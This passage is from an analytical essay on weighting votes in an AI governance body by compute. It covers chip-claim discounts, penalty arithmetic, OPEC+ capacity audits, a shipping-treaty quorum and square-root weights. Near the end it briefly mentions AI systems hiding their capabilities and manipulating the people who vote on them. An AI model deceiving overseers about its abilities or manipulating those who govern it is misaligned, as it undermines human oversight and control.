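A scheme might instead credit every unverified chip at 50%, on the theory that actors exaggerate. This is simple but doesn't work. If the discount is d, an actor that claims x unverified chips gets credit for (1 − d)x. A liar that wants credit for 150,000 chips just claims

150,000 / (1 − d)

which is 300,000 at a 50% discount. Only honest actors lose.

Suppose that C has 200,000 real chips but only half are verified, so at half credit for the rest it is credited with 150,000. B has 150,000 verified chips and now claims 300,000 more that don't exist, which brings its credited total to 300,000. A then has 52.6% of the votes, B 31.6% and C 15.8%. B has more weight than its original lie would have given it under full credit, while C has lost a third of its true weight. A larger discount would only make B claim more.

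The discount has to depend on the evidence for each batch of chips. Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should matter:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the chips are real / chance of it if they are false)

An actor makes the same claim whether its chips are real or false, so the claim alone leaves the odds where they were. Suppose a batch has a matching sales record from the chip maker, and officials put the odds at even. They then find that the site draws the right amount of power. If 90% of real batches would pass that check and 10% of false ones would, the odds rise to nine to one. B's doubtful chips might break down like this:

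| Chips | Evidence | Probability | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | Maker's sales record and matching power use | 90% | 54,000 |
| 60,000 | Maker's sales record only | 50% | 30,000 |
| 30,000 | Reseller's invoice only | 20% | 6,000 |

The credits add up to 90,000, or 60% of 150,000, as before. But if B now claims another 150,000 chips without any documents, those chips should get no credit, rather than 60%. Even 1% would be too much, because B could claim 15 million chips and get credit for 150,000.

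Evidence that is easy to forge has the same weakness. If an invoice always earned 20% credit, B could make up for the discount by producing five times as many invoices. Serial numbers in the makers' records are better evidence because an actor can't create more of them by itself.

### How large a penalty has to be

Penalties could make false claims unprofitable even when officials miss most of them. Suppose that a false chip is worth v to its claimant, that officials detect it with probability p, and that a claimant who gets caught loses the benefit and pays a fine F. The expected profit from the false chip is

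(1 − p)v − pF

This is negative when

F > v(1 − p) / p

If the chance of detection, p, is 0.5, the fine must exceed the gain from cheating, v. It must exceed nine times the gain at p = 0.1 and 99 times at p = 0.01. If the cheat has already used the false votes and officials can't reverse the decision, the fine must exceed v/p, which is ten times the gain at p = 0.1.

A fine that large can exceed the votes an actor has. To lose nine chips' worth of votes for each of its 150,000 false chips, B would need 1.35 million real chips, but it has only 150,000. Losing all of its real votes for one period would roughly equal the gain from the lie, which is enough to deter B only if p is above one half. Instead, the scheme could suspend B for nine periods or, as Gonka does, require a deposit that it can confiscate.

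Deposits large enough to deter lying are expensive for honest actors. If B valued its extra 12 percentage points at $50 million a year, each false chip would be worth about $333, and with a chance of detection of p = 0.1, the deposit would have to be $3,000 per chip. A would have to set aside $1.5 billion for its 500,000 honestly declared chips, which would cost it $75 million a year at 5% interest. Raising the chance of detection to one half would cut A's total deposit to $167 million.

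Sampling detects big lies more easily than small ones. Ten random requests to see a chip would almost certainly expose a list that was half false, and would have about a 10% chance of exposing one that was 1% false. With ten requests, a fine of about nine and a half times the gain would therefore deter lies of 1% or more, provided that officials fined B for the whole lie and not just for the chip they asked to see.

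The formula also assumes that a state caught cheating cannot avoid the penalty. But a state can usually leave an organisation, so no penalty can be much larger than the value of staying in.

### Oil reserves and oil quotas

OPEC, a group of oil-exporting countries that agree to limit their output, has dealt for decades with members who gain from reporting large numbers. In the 1980s a member's quota depended partly on its reserves, the oil it could still extract. *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data*, in Oil & Gas Journal, reports that Kuwait's reserves rose by 26 billion barrels in 1984; in 1986 the United Arab Emirates' rose by more than 64 billion and Iran's by 34 billion; in 1987 Iraq's rose by 28 billion; and in 1988 Saudi Arabia's rose by 85 billion, for a total of more than 237 billion barrels.

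The Geography of Transport Systems' *Estimated Oil Reserves, Selected OPEC Countries, 1980-1991 (billions of barrels)*, which gives somewhat different dates and amounts, notes that nobody had discovered significant new fields and that oil prices were falling. It considers attempts to gain larger quotas the main reason for the increases. Oil & Gas Journal more cautiously presents this as one explanation among several. The older figures may also have been too low. Los Angeles Times' *New Study Says OPEC Oil Production Capacity Declined 36% Since 1979* describes a report to the US Department of Energy that found that OPEC's pumping capacity had fallen sharply while members were reporting more oil in the ground. Both figures could be right because they measure different things, but reserves were clearly a poor guide to what a member could produce.

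OPEC also considered other measures. Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's challenge* explains that quotas based on past production encourage members to pump more when demand is high, and that figures for domestic consumption and production costs are hard to get or compare. Members couldn't agree on a formula, though they accepted that production capacity sets a practical upper limit.

In November 2025 OPEC+ (OPEC and allies led by Russia) approved independent assessments of each member's maximum sustainable capacity. Argus' *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) gives the definition as the average daily output that a country could reach within 90 days and keep up for a year, including planned maintenance. A compute scheme could use a similar definition. But the OPEC+ assessments also consider planned drilling and new projects, and the equivalent for compute would be giving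 votes for chips on order.

### Members the assessor can't inspect

OPEC+ planned to appoint an American firm, DeGolyer and MacNaughton, for 19 of its 22 members. The other three, Russia, Iran and Venezuela, were under US sanctions. *OPEC+ Members to Undergo Annual Oil Capacity Audit Under New Plan* (Lawler, Ghaddar and Astakhova, 2025) reports that these three countries objected to a US firm, and that the sanctions might have made its work difficult anyway. OPEC+ therefore expected to appoint an Indian firm for Russia and Venezuela.

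Iran's capacity for 2027 was to equal its average output from August to October 2026, as estimated by outside sources including Argus. This resembles a cautious lower estimate, because a country can produce less than its capacity but not more. The rule was probably harsh on Iran, which had been at war that year. However, Asharq Al-Awsat's *«أوبك بلس» يعتمد نتائج مراجعة القدرات الإنتاجية مرجعاً لخطوط الأساس في 2027* (2026) reports that Iran ended up relying on domestic data. If so, the member hardest to inspect got close to full credit.

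A compute scheme could copy both original solutions. China might accept a Swiss or Indian assessor even if it refused an American one, and a site that admits no assessor could get credit only for work it can show it does. But some assessors may be stricter than others, so each should also assess a few of the same sites.

OPEC+ already uses outside sources to monitor output because of past disputes over members' reported production. Capacity is harder to estimate. Lawler and colleagues point out that the members had not pumped without limits for more than five years, so nobody had recently seen their maximum. In October 2025, 12 of the 18 members with quotas were producing less than allowed. According to Trend's *Global oil market faces potential 3.8-mb/d surplus in early 2027*, the research firm Rystad Energy expects the 17 members with quotas to produce about 32.3 million barrels a day in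 early 2027, against combined targets of 34.45 million. Data centres have a big advantage over oil fields because they can show their full capacity in an hour.

### Iraq disputes its number

The first assessments were late. The Straits Times' *OPEC+ delays oil capacity review after Iran war disrupts expansion plans* reports that the war had delayed projects across the Middle East and that some members hadn't supplied their data. When the results arrived in November 2026, Iraq rejected its figure.

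| Figure for Iraq | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| Output in October, outside sources used by OPEC | 4.49 |
| Output in October, reported by Iraq | almost 4.9 |
| Capacity, International Energy Agency | 4.87 |
| Capacity, OPEC+ assessors | about 4.9 |
| Capacity, claimed by Iraq | 5.2 |
| Quota sought by Iraq | 5.9 |

Iraq's claims and the output figures come from Hindustan Times' *Iraq rejects OPEC review that puts oil production capacity below 5 million*, and the International Energy Agency's estimate comes from Fakti.bg's *Iraq disputes OPEC+ assessment of its oil capacity*. The agency's estimate is within about 1% of the assessors' figure, so the assessors' figure looks reasonable. Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas* explains why the difference still matters to Iraq: when all members cut output by the same percentage, a higher assessed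 capacity gives a higher target. After a 10% cut, Iraq could produce 4.68 million barrels a day on its own figure but only 4.41 million on the assessors'.

On 29 November the ministers endorsed the assessments as the reference for 2027. But according to TASS's *OPEC+ Maximum Sustainable Production Capacity assessment to be over by April 2027*, they gave members until the end of March for further talks with the assessors and put off a decision on output until June. OPEC+ didn't publish the national results, so outsiders can check only those that leak.

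Gulf News' *Iraq considers suspending OPEC membership after Saudi Arabia rejects higher oil quota* reports that Iraqi officials were leaning towards suspending their country's membership. Angola had left OPEC in 2024 over its quota, and the United Arab Emirates left in 2026 after years of asking for a larger quota, then raised its output to record levels. Members can therefore reject an independent assessment even when its number is credible. In a compute scheme, an actor that left would lose its votes but keep its chips, so the actors with the most compute could most credibly threaten to leave.

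OPEC+ also has weak penalties. In the communiqué approving the assessments, OPEC (2025) stressed its "compensation mechanism", under which members that overproduce must later produce correspondingly less. In the penalty formula, giving back the gain is the same as a fine of zero, so it doesn't deter any member that has some chance of getting away with overproducing.

### Counting ships before a treaty takes effect

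A shipping treaty is a better precedent for a quorum. In 2004, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a convention to stop ships from spreading invasive species in their ballast water. The convention would take effect a year after at least 30 states with a combined 35% of the world's merchant tonnage had ratified it.

In late 2015 new ratifications brought the total so close to 35% that the IMO checked the fleet figures before announcing a result, and found the total slightly short. Finland's accession in September 2016 raised it to 35.14%, and the convention came into force a year later. If the ratifying states' share had been 0.4% smaller in relative terms, it would have missed the threshold.

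The IMO could settle such a narrow margin because merchant ships have unique numbers, tonnage certificates and a flag state that registers them. Estimates of compute are much less precise. If officials knew the ratifying states' share of compute only to within a fifth, an estimate of 35% would mean the true share could be anywhere from 28% to 42%. A compute treaty should therefore specify in advance which records count, on what date, and who settles disputes over the figures. It could also require the low end of the estimate to pass the threshold before the treaty takes effect.

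A ship's tonnage counts towards the state where it is registered, wherever its owner lives. Panama and Liberia have huge registered fleets that mostly belong to foreigners. If a treaty counted chips by the country that hosts them, a small state with cheap electricity could become similarly important.

### Making less depend on the number

Another option is to design the votes so that errors matter less, for example by using broad bands. Suppose members with fewer than 100,000 H100-equivalents get one vote, those with at least 100,000 but fewer than 400,000 get two, and those with at least 400,000 but fewer than 1.6 million get four. A then has four votes and B and C have two each, whether B has 150,000 chips or 300,000. If B has 150,000, it would have to claim 250,000 chips it doesn't have to gain more votes.

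Bands remove most small disputes over chip counts, but they make the remaining ones, near the edges of bands, more valuable to win. An actor with 390,000 chips could double its votes by falsely claiming 10,000 more. If actors' sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across a fourfold band, about half of them will be within a factor of 1.4 of an edge. Epoch AI's estimates for single sites have roughly that much error.

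The scheme could reduce disputes by making it harder to change bands than to stay in one. An actor could move up only when the cautious low estimate of its compute is above the edge between two bands, and down only when the high estimate is below that edge. Chandra and colleagues use a similar idea to decide whether an AI system may run. The system needs a larger margin of support to start than to continue, so its permission doesn't switch on and off with every small change.

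### Fees that rise with votes

Charging a fee for each vote would make exaggeration cost money. If the members split a $100 million bill by weight, B's exaggeration would add about $12.4 million to its share. That may be too little to deter a company whose real chips cost billions of dollars. A flat fee per vote also gives an actor reason to seek either as many votes as possible or as few as possible, as the earlier example of joint declarations showed.

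A fee that rises faster than the votes avoids these extremes but still doesn't produce honest declarations. Suppose an actor pays $50,000 × w² for w percentage points of weight, and each point is worth $2 million to it. Another point costs roughly $100,000 × w, so the actor will keep buying until it has 20 points, regardless of how much compute it really has. The scheme would be selling votes, which doesn't require counting chips.

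Some international organisations openly tie votes to what members contribute. Forethought's overview notes that World Bank votes follow members' shares of its capital, and that votes at ITER, an international fusion project, follow contributions. But this link can weaken over time. The overview cites a complaint that the United States now has more influence at the World Bank than its current costs justify.

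### Square-root weights

A third design gives each actor votes in proportion to some power k of its compute:

votes = C^k

With k = 1, votes are proportional to compute, and with k = 0 every actor gets one vote. The International Monetary Fund applies a mild version of this to its members' quotas, which largely determine their votes. According to Forethought, the IMF uses a "compression factor" of 0.95 to make the quotas less unequal, and distributes about 5% of the votes separately as basic votes. At 0.95, an actor that doubles the compute it claims still gets 1.93 times as many votes, so this protects only slightly against false claims.

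Square-root weights, with k = 0.5, give much more protection. Doubling a claim raises the votes by only 41%. In the three-actor example, the shares become:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True compute | 45.9% | 25.1% | 29.0% |
| With B's false claim | 41.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% |

B gains 7 points instead of 12. More importantly, its lie doesn't change any decision under simple majority, because any two actors have a majority and no single actor does, whether or not B lies.

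But square-root weights reward actors for splitting up their compute. An actor with 100 units gets 10 votes, while four actors with 25 units each get 5 votes each, or 20 in total. If A divided its chips equally among four companies it secretly controlled, its share of the votes would rise from 45.9% to 62.9%, which is more than it would have under proportional weights. In general, splitting into n equal parts multiplies an actor's votes by √n. If the exponent k were above 1, actors would gain by merging instead, so only proportional weights (k = 1) remove both incentives.

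*Resourced Authority* also relies on square roots, so it faces the same problem. People who support or oppose letting an AI system run pay into two funds, and each side's strength is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. In one example, five supporters contribute 4 units each and a single opponent contributes 36. The supporters win by 100 to 36 despite paying less in total. But if the opponent could pose as three people contributing 12 each, the opposition would score 108 and win. Chandra and colleagues therefore have to assume that some outside system has already verified that every participant is a distinct human.

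Square-root weights could therefore work for states, which can't easily divide themselves. They would be a poor choice for companies unless officials could trace common ownership, and an even worse one for AI systems that can copy themselves.

### Whether compute is the right thing to measure

Watson argues in *Beyond Compute* that even a perfect count of chips would measure capability poorly. Small models can match larger ones by making many attempts at a problem, and developers can improve a finished model by giving it tools or a better procedure for using them. Watson also argues that open-source developers usually reproduce a leading proprietary model in less than a year, so the owner of the most chips may not keep its lead for long.

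Watson proposes scoring AI systems on 13 factors instead. Training compute makes up 7% of the score and the compute needed to run the system 9%, while autonomy and emergent capabilities make up 11% each. A system that scored ten out of ten on both kinds of compute and zero on everything else would get 1.6 overall.

The score is meant for judging AI systems, not for distributing votes. Compute may be a rough measure, but inspectors can count chips, and most of the score's factors would be harder to verify. One is deceptiveness, which includes a system's ability to hide what it can do. If votes depended on the score, members would also argue over the percentages, which Watson lists without deriving. And weighting votes by capability might reward developers for making their systems more dangerous.

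That reply doesn't answer the objection about legitimacy. Owning a data centre doesn't obviously entitle anyone to decide matters that affect people who own none. Chandra and colleagues would instead give a broad group of affected people the authority to allocate compute. An AI system with enough net support would get a compute budget that grows with that support, up to a safety limit that support cannot raise. The system itself would have no say. Their model applies only where there is an identifiable community and people can reverse the harms, and they leave open how to stop an AI system from manipulating the people who vote on it.

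The best defence of compute weights is that they suit narrow questions. Forethought notes that organisations that manage commodity trade have long weighted votes by imports and exports, because their tasks are limited and their criteria are easy to define. Hosts on a computing network who vote on how to test their own chips are in a similar position. A vote on whether anyone may train a more dangerous model is different, because it affects far more people than those who own chips.

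For broader questions, a scheme could require two majorities, one of compute and one of members. The International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group, needs three fifths of its members and 85% of the voting power to amend its articles. In the three-actor example, suppose a decision needs more than half of the compute and at least two of the three actors. A can pass anything with either B or C but nothing alone, and B and C can't pass anything without A. This is true on both the declared and the real figures, so B's 150,000 false chips wouldn't change any result. The rule needs a reliable list of members, which is easier to establish for states than for companies or AI systems.
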